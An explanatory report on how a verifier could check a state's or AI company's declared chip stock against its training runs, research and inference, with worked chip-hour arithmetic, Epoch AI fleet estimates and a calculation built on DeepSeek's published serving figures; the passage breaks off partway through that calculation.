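# Checking a declared AI chip stock against everything it must run: training, research and inference

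## What is a declared chip stock, and how is it checked against one training run?

A declared chip stock is the number and types of AI chips that a state or company says it holds or rents on a given date. An AI chip is a processor designed for machine learning, whose arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia sells the most, and analysts count other companies' chips in units of one Nvidia chip, the H100.

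AI developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they make a model by running huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal values, step by step, until its output is good. In inference, they run the trained model to produce output, for customers or for their own purposes. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, so a count of chips puts a ceiling on how much training their owner can have done. A verifier (whoever checks the declaration, such as a treaty body, another state or an outside analyst) can look for signs that the owner did more than that. The usual method is to estimate the computation used to train one finished model and work out whether the declared chips could have supplied it.

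### Why an agreement would count chips

Proposals to limit AI by treaty often target the scale of training, since the models trained with the most computation tend to be the most capable. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation and supervise smaller ones down to a second, lower limit. The proposal focuses on chips because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones, made by a narrow supply chain. Inspectors can count them, whereas algorithms and data are much easier to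 copy and hide.

Under such a treaty the parties would report their own chips, and the reports would be checked. The MIRI draft combines mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence work and inspections. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes a version that needs no new technology. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips do and use it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

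*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), uses "declared" to mean only "self-reported". In its account, the verifier must confirm that the party uses its chips as declared and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues think this work could decide whether agreements happen, because a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs.

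Companies could also make declarations, to a regulator or to the public. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each AI company log all the computation it uses, publish how it is divided among different kinds of work, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check the result. They want to make a slowdown verifiable, so that a company that promised to use less computation to make its models more capable could show what its chips were doing instead.

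No international agreement to declare chips and limit training was in force at the start of December 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, and recent diplomacy has dealt with other matters. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, a planned mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, and the United States had just signed a declaration on supply chain security with nine partners (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times'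 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke there against global regulation of AI.

Some AI developers have begun to limit themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's chief executive also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These are company decisions and proposals, so anyone trying a chip check today has to work from voluntary disclosures and outside estimates.

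### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took, which exceeds 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) for the largest models. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it could perform each second with no delays.

Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip spends on each number, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Peak speed below always means dense 16-bit speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100. ("Dense" leaves out the higher figures that manufacturers quote for calculations full of zeros, which the chip can skip.)

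Fleets contain many types of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each processor in Nvidia's later GB200 systems as 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 chip comes to about two thirds of one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI, calculates these ratios from 8-bit speeds. The ratio is the same at 16-bit for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so Epoch AI's fleet totals fit the 16-bit convention well enough for this purpose.

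No chip runs at its peak speed for long, because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips and stands idle when a neighbouring chip fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload turns into useful operations. At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak it refers to. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost, which would be 100% of the same chip's 16-bit peak.

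The last unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. A thousand chips supply 24,000 chip-hours in a day, and a fleet's capacity over any period is the sum of its chip-hours. One H100 running for an hour at 35% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP.

### Inferring the size of a training run

To check a declaration against a model, a verifier needs to know how many FLOP the training took. Developers often keep that number secret, so analysts infer it. This works best when the model's parameter count (the number of internal values that training adjusts) and quantity of training data are both public. A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six FLOP per parameter per token (a small unit of text that the model reads). By that rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used parameter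 count and dataset size to estimate 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, and labels the estimate high-precision.

A training run's cost gives a rougher estimate of its compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To illustrate the conversion, if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, which yield 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation. The result is sensitive to the price, the utilisation and the meaning of "a few", and Epoch AI's range for this model runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine.

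When a model's cost and dataset size are both unknown, analysts estimate its training computation from similar models. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels "speculative", is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the guess that the model took more computation than smaller models in the same family.

A verifier also can't check a declaration using a training compute estimate made by multiplying the developer's reported chip count by the length of the run. That estimate is sensible for many purposes, but dividing it by the length of the run only gives back the reported chip count. To test the declaration, the training figure has to come from another source.

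Whatever the method, the result normally covers only the final training run, which produced the released model, and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before it.

### The single-run check

With an inferred FLOP figure in hand, the verifier divides it by what one chip could have contributed:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × duration)

The largest published estimate of a training run's compute is the hardest test of a declared stock. In September 2025 Epoch AI's largest estimate was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to the background section of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

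If the run lasted 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% utilisation, each H100 would have contributed 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 million = 2.72 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the run's 5 × 10^26 FLOP by that gives about 184,000 H100e, or about 397 million chip-hours over the 90 days. Declaring fewer chips than this would look suspicious.

The 35% and the 90 days are assumptions, since outsiders seldom know either. The number of chips needed for the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP depends on both, as shown below.

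| Length of run | 25% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 386,000 H100e | 276,000 H100e | 214,000 H100e |
| 90 days | 257,000 H100e | 184,000 H100e | 143,000 H100e |
| 120 days | 193,000 H100e | 138,000 H100e | 107,000 H100e |

Only the developer knows the true values, so it has room to explain a low count. A company that declared only 100,000 H100e could say that its run took 165 days, which is long enough for that many chips to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. It could also say that it trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which lets the same chips perform up to twice as many operations. To rule out such answers, the verifier would need independent evidence about when the run began or how it was done.

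Developers with large fleets would not need an excuse to pass. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the disclosures into a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). A run on the scale of Grok 4 would have occupied about a tenth of that for three months, or 22% in the least favourable case in the table. If OpenAI had trained such a model and declared only 200,000 H100e, it would have passed the check while leaving out more than 1.5 million.

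The comparison sets one company's model against another's fleet, and the same run would take a larger share of a smaller developer's fleet. SpaceXAI's own fleet at the end of 2025 was about 615,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median, so the run would have taken 30% of it, and a larger share of whatever the company had when the training happened. A state would declare the chips of many developers and cloud companies together. OpenAI's whole fleet was only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, so the Grok-sized run would be between 1% and 1.6% of the world total.

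Larger runs than Grok 4 may well have taken place since, as "largest known" depends on what outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On the same assumptions, a run five times the size of Grok 4 would need around 920,000 H100e, more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But that fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so if both trends continued, the share used by a single run would rise only slowly.

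The same arithmetic can be reversed to calculate how much training a chip stock allows. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses a data centre's 16-bit speed to calculate how many models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, it could train in a month. The largest site could train more than 20 a month in December 2025, and Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

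Passing the single-run check therefore shows only that the owner had enough chips to train one model, which was hardly in doubt for a developer of OpenAI's size. The check doesn't put an upper limit on the true stock or show how the owner used the rest of the chips. To learn more from the declaration, a verifier has to ask what the other nine tenths of the fleet were used for.

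## How does a budget for the whole fleet add up?

To account for the other nine tenths of a fleet, a verifier picks a period, such as a year, and compares everything the chips could have done in that time with everything the developer used them for. This comparison is a fleet-wide budget:

available chip-hours = serving + final training runs + research compute + idle or broken chips + unexplained remainder

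Available chip-hours are the capacity of the fleet's working chips over the period. Serving is inference for customers, whether or not they pay, and outsiders estimate it from usage or revenue. A year may include several final training runs, and a run that crosses the start or end of the period counts only for the days inside it. Research compute covers everything else the developer does with its chips: experiments, abandoned runs, making training data and internal use of its own models.

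Idle or broken chips do no work at all, so a chip working at 35% of its peak speed isn't idle. The verifier already allowed for its delays when dividing the FLOP by 35% to get chip-hours, and counting them again as idle time would overstate the uses.

The budget counts chip-hours because the same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its share prospectus, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

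The unexplained remainder is whatever number makes the two sides equal, so the equation always holds and the verifier learns something only from the remainder's size and sign. A large positive remainder leaves room for an undeclared workload. A negative remainder, or shortfall, means that the declared chips could not have done all the work.

Treaty verification researchers call this method compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart propose one form of it, a register of chip use. Baker and colleagues describe the ideal as declared uses that add up to 100% of the computing done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verifying every workload while keeping its contents private.

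Converting workloads to chip-hours can introduce errors in either direction. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that takes 10^25 FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. If the chips average 35% of their peak speed, counting the repeated operations, the run takes 11.9 million H100-hours rather than 7.9 million. A verifier who used the 10^25 figure would find 4 million unexplained chip-hours, even though the developer had used them for the training run.

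Newer chips cause an error in the other direction, because they run models better than you would expect from their peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore do almost 80% more of this work than a year earlier. A verifier using last year's rate would overestimate the chip-hours needed for serving and might see a shortfall where there was none.

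### The shortfall test and the remainder test

Since nobody outside the company knows any entry exactly, the remainder is a range. In the shortfall test, which looks for undeclared chips, the verifier takes the highest plausible capacity for the declared chips and the lowest plausible figure for every use. If the uses still add up to more than the declared chips could supply, the owner probably has undeclared chips.

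The remainder test is meant to detect undeclared work on declared chips, so it uses the lowest plausible capacity and the highest plausible figure for every use. If chip-hours still remain, the developer either left them idle or used them for something missing from the budget.

Suppose a developer declares about 46,000 H100e, which over three months could supply between 90 and 110 million chip-hours. All the figures in this example are invented. The final training run took 20 to 25 million chip-hours, serving 30 to 50 million and research 20 to 50 million, and idle or broken chips account for another 5 to 10 million. Adding the uses one at a time gives these totals, in millions of chip-hours:

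| Uses counted | Lowest total | Highest total | Smallest possible remainder | Largest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 20 | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| and serving | 50 | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| and research compute | 70 | 125 | −35 | 40 |
| and idle or broken chips | 75 | 135 | −45 | 35 |

Each added use raises the lowest total or leaves it unchanged, so the shortfall test gets stronger as the list grows. If the developer had declared only half as many chips, those chips could have supplied at most 55 million chip-hours. The training run alone would fit easily within that capacity, and training and serving together would just fit. The verifier would detect the missing chips only after adding research, which would bring the lowest total to 70 million chip-hours.

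The remainder test gets weaker as the verifier adds uncertain uses, because they raise the highest possible total more than the lowest. Training and serving leave at least 15 million chip-hours unexplained, but that isn't suspicious because the company is known to do research too. Research might have taken as much as 50 million. Once the verifier allows for that, the smallest possible remainder is negative, and the verifier can no longer show that any chip-hours are unexplained. A use that the verifier knows exactly lowers both ends of the remainder by the same amount, without widening the range.

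A treaty body may want reassurance more than an accusation. For that it needs the largest possible remainder, which is 35 million chip-hours in the last row of the table. At 35% utilisation, that is enough for a hidden training run of about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the budget rules out anything bigger. This holds only if the low figures for the declared uses are sound, and a developer hiding a run would want to exaggerate those uses.

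### Why a year-end count overstates the year

A declaration gives a stock of chips on one date, and the budget needs a capacity over a period. For a fast-growing fleet the two are very different. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's fleet at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 a year later. If it grew at a steady exponential rate in between, its average size over 2025 was

average = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start) = 1,357,000 ÷ ln(4.52) ≈ 900,000 H100e

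An average of 900,000 chips over the 8,760 hours in a year supplies about 7.9 billion chip-hours. Using the year-end count instead gives 15.3 billion, almost twice as much. That mistake could lead a verifier to miss a real shortfall of several billion chip-hours, or to find a huge unexplained remainder in an honest company's accounts. The start-of-year count gives only 3.4 billion, which nearly any plausible set of uses would exceed.

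Steady growth is itself a guess. If OpenAI had added the same number of chips every day, the average would have been about 1.06 million H100e and the year's capacity 9.3 billion chip-hours, 18% more than on the exponential path. In practice chips arrive in large blocks, as they did at SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. According to Epoch AI, the completed Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e, and another 278,000 came online at Colossus 2 by October 2025. If Colossus 1 had been complete since January and the new block had started work on 1 October, the two sites would have averaged about 345,000 H100e over the year, compared with 554,000 at the end.

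Shorter periods reduce the problem. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, the count at the end of a quarter overstates that quarter's average by 20%. The overstatement falls to 6% for a month and 3% for two weeks, the interval that Dean and Larsen suggest for companies' reports. But with shorter periods, more of the work will span more than one period, and a large training run can last for months. The verifier would need to know how much of the run fell in each period, which the developer may not disclose.

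### Chips that have been sold but are not yet running

A state might draw up its declaration from purchase records, and a verifier might use such records to check it. But chips start work some time after the seller books the sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips when their maker records the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, in which case the chips still have to reach a data centre and be installed.

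Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. So between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI computing power sold by then may not have been available for any workload. The gap persists as long as sales keep growing. Juniewicz and You find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also grows at that rate, a one-quarter delay always leaves about a fifth of it not yet running.

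There is little direct evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and revenue in 2025, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Early in 2025, many of Nvidia's GB200 systems sat unused for months after delivery because their racks overheated. Delays also vary between batches, so a single average is misleading. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips wait a year in storage while the rest start almost at once, so applying a one-year delay to all of them would understate the working fleet.

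For the shortfall test, the verifier should assume that chips start work quickly, since this gives the highest capacity. For the remainder test, it should assume the longest plausible delay before they start, because a developer accused of hiding a workload could reply that many of its chips were still in boxes. Inspectors at the data centre could check that claim far more easily than an analyst working from sales records.

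### Which chips belong to the fleet

Capacity and uses must cover the same chips, and for large AI developers it is hard to say which chips those are. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI therefore estimates ownership and use separately, listing these rented chips under the cloud companies in one set of estimates and under the developers in the other. Adding the two sets together would count the same chips twice.

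An agreement that asked for declarations would have to choose whether the owner or the tenant declares rented chips. The owner knows where the chips are and can show them to inspectors, while the tenant knows what they were used for. If each company could leave it to the other, some chips might go undeclared. States face a similar choice between declaring the chips on their territory and declaring those their companies own or rent, since American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China.

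Chips can also move between fleets quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic can largely cancel the arrangement at 90 days' notice, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Declarations in April and July would have put Colossus 1 in different fleets, and a budget for the whole year would have to split its chip-hours between them.

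Google and Meta pose a different problem because their AI laboratories share chips with the parent company's other businesses. Google rents chips to outside customers, and both companies use many for recommender systems, the models that choose which advertisements and posts people see. A verifier could budget for the whole parent company, whose total stock is easier to estimate, but the budget would then need entries for advertising and cloud customers, about which outsiders know little. A budget for the laboratory alone has a more familiar list of uses, but the laboratory's stock depends on how the parent divides its chips, and the parent could move a workload into or out of that budget without buying or selling anything.

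The last ambiguity is whether to count chips that run a company's models on a partner's cloud. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on Azure, using chips that OpenAI doesn't control and probably doesn't include in its total. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that counting them might add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, and at most 50%. In its September account, it treated 25% as a high estimate. Based on the end-2025 figures, 25% would be around 436,000 H100e.

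Anthropic's figures follow the opposite convention. Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet probably includes the chips that serve its models on partners' clouds, at roughly 10% of the total in 2025, because Anthropic pays for them. A verifier who counted worldwide use of OpenAI's models but only OpenAI's own chips could find a shortfall that was really the computing Microsoft supplies. The verifier must either exclude Azure customers' use or add the Azure chips that serve them to the capacity.

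### How Epoch AI estimates the fleets

Epoch AI covers five American developers, starting from what each company has revealed. Its figures also show how precise an outside estimate of a fleet can be.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the delay in installation, and divides the added power by what each type needs. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and a GB200 processor takes about 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100 equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figures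 cover only its computing equipment and a 10% chance that they cover the whole facility, including cooling, in which case the fleet is smaller.

Spending gives a second estimate of the fleet. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate the company's spending rate at the end of each year, then divides by the price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power model. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The average for 2025 depends less on the method. Using the spending figures for both the start and end of the year gives about 965,000 H100e, 7% above the average from power.

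Spending is useful for a budget because a year's bill is already a total and needs no averaging. At $2 a chip-hour, $16.3 billion buys 8.2 billion chip-hours, close to the 7.9 billion calculated from the fleet's growth. But the price is uncertain. Long contracts signed around mid-2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, and at $1.60 the same money buys 10.2 billion chip-hours.

Anthropic has published no power figure. Epoch AI relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI used the memo to argue that it had a structural lead over Anthropic. Since OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity.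 Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference. The low end of the range can also be checked against physical capacity, since Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic was renting many more chips elsewhere.

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent companies bought, subtracts those not yet running and guesses the laboratory's share. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and about 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running total (1.58 million H100e). For Meta Superintelligence Labs, it assumes a little over half of Meta's running chips and calls its reasoning "pretty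 rough". Its estimate for SpaceXAI comes from counts of the chips at the company's two Colossus sites, plus a small allowance for rented ones.

The estimates for the end of each year are below. The averages in the last column assume steady exponential growth, as in the OpenAI calculation.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Average over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
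| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 900,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 880,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 560,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 540,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 370,000 |

The SpaceXAI figure comes from the announcement of the estimates, and Epoch AI's methodology page now gives 635,000. All five fleets have probably grown a great deal since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 a chip-hour, that would buy about as many chip-hours as the table's average implies for all of 2025, though Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price for Colossus.

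Some of these estimates depend more than others on information from the companies they describe. If OpenAI declared 1.7 million H100e, agreement with Epoch AI's figure would prove little, because OpenAI supplied the power numbers behind it. The figures for Google and Meta come from sales records and analysts' reports about chip makers, which the two companies would find harder to influence, but the guess about the laboratory's share makes these figures much less precise.

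Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that each interval comes from drawing every uncertain input at random many times, calculating the fleet each time, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. A fleet can therefore be larger than the top of its interval, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves a one in twenty chance that OpenAI had more than 2.19 million H100e. Combining the low ends of the 2024 and 2025 intervals gives OpenAI a capacity of about 5.7 billion chip-hours over 2025, and combining the high ends gives about 9.9 billion. A shortfall test would have to use the higher figure, and a remainder test the lower one.

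## How many chips does it take to serve a known volume of use?

Serving is usually the entry that outsiders can see best, because developers like to announce how many tokens their models process. To estimate the number of chips from such an announcement, a verifier splits the tokens into kinds, works out how much arithmetic and memory traffic each kind requires, divides by what one chip can supply, and allows for busy and quiet hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published both the number of tokens and the number of chips for one day of its service, so anyone can check the method against a known answer.

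### The work in one token

A language model reads a prompt (input tokens) and writes a reply (output tokens). Often it has read much of the prompt before, because each new message in a conversation comes with the whole earlier exchange. The model stores intermediate results for every token it reads in a key-value (KV) cache. If the provider keeps the cache, the model doesn't need to process those tokens again. A usage count therefore mixes new input, cached input and output, and cached input takes very little arithmetic.

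Each new input or output token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, because the model uses each one in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work as running it forwards.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which most of the parameters are divided into blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). A token therefore takes about 74 billion FLOP. A verifier who used the full parameter count would get an estimate 18 times as high.

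Attention, the operation through which a token draws on the tokens before it, adds more work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the number of operations for each token as

attention FLOP = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

where the context is everything the model has in front of it, and heads and layers are parts of the model that repeat the operation. The work for one token grows with the length of the context, so doubling the length of a new prompt roughly quadruples the attention work on the whole prompt. In short prompts this is a small addition to the two FLOP per active parameter, but in very long ones it can be the larger part.

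The leading American developers don't publish these numbers for their main models, so outsiders have to guess them. Some try to work backwards from prices, as the chip designer Reiner Pope does for the memory costs of long contexts in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*.

### Why reading and writing run into different limits

Counting FLOP is not enough, because a chip also has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its processors. Epoch AI assumes that each stage of serving takes as long as the slower of the two jobs, computing or moving data, since a chip can do both at the same time. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

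To read a prompt, the chips process all its tokens together, so the parameters are read from memory only once. The arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond for each user. With more than a handful of users, the arithmetic takes much longer than the memory traffic, so computing speed sets the limit.

Writing is different because each output token depends on the one before it, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for every token. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 868 milliseconds of memory traffic, even if the arithmetic is trivial. Fetching each user's cache for every token adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole reply. The limit here is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

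Providers get round this by batching, which means serving many users at once so that they share each reading of the parameters. They can also use the idle processors to read new prompts while the memory is busy with replies. With both techniques, Epoch AI's idealised time for a batch of B users, in milliseconds, is

time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

Dividing the output by this time shows how strongly the rack's speed depends on the size of the batch:

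| Users served at once | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 11,400 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 |

Beyond 869 users, computing speed limits the rack, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. A provider with few customers can't fill such batches, so it may need far more chips per token than a popular one. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, points out that mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Different users' tokens activate different experts, so the chips may have to load nearly all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek V3 at every step, even though each token uses only 37 billion.

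Long contexts slow the chips further because they add attention work and enlarge the cache. Epoch AI applied its model to the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, assuming they all served Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the chips could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 input tokens the rate falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million, a fortieth of the first figure.

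A developer that sells fast replies has to use smaller batches, and therefore more chips to serve the same volume. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, describe a trade-off between a system's total token output and the speed at which each user receives tokens. Epoch AI assumes at least 35 tokens a second for each user. A benchmark that Nvidia uses for agents sets tiers of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, with shorter waits for the first token in the faster tiers.

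Software can partly compensate through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing at a given batch size and raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. A verifier who ignored it would overestimate the number of chips needed.

The memory arithmetic also assumes chips with separate high-bandwidth memory, like Nvidia's. Processors from Groq and Cerebras keep their memory on the chip itself instead. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Groq's processor moves 150 terabytes a second, about 15 times as much as an Nvidia B200. A verifier would need a separate calculation for any such chips in the declaration.

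### From ideal speed to real speed

To measure how far real systems fall short of these ideal figures, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model on Nvidia chips. Its model fit the tests best when it assumed that the chips reached 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack, at 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, from about 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000, or about 5,600 per chip.

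The number of chips then follows from

average chips = tokens per day ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip)

The verifier has to apply this to new input and output separately, because a chip handles the two at very different speeds.

### One day at DeepSeek

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account of the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Output reached each user at 20 to 22 tokens a second, and the average context length per output token was 4,989 tokens.

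The service ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak computing speed but slower links between chips. DeepSeek grouped them in nodes of eight and used 226.75 nodes on average, or 1,814 chips, which comes to 43,536 chip-hours over 24 hours. DeepSeek reported that a node processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. At those speeds, the service would need about 95 nodes for input and 131 for output.

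A verifier who knew the token counts, the model and the type of chip, but not the number of nodes, could predict that number most simply by counting operations. The service processed 266 billion new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens at 74 billion FLOP per token, which is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP over the day. At 35% of 16-bit peak speed, that takes 1,062 chips, or 133 nodes.

A more careful prediction treats reading and writing separately and borrows Epoch AI's efficiencies. For reading, DeepSeek used mostly 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H800 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 65% of that, each chip reads about 17,600 new tokens a second. The service took in 3.1 million a second on average, so it needed 175 chips, or 22 nodes. (This leaves out attention, which would raise the figure somewhat.)

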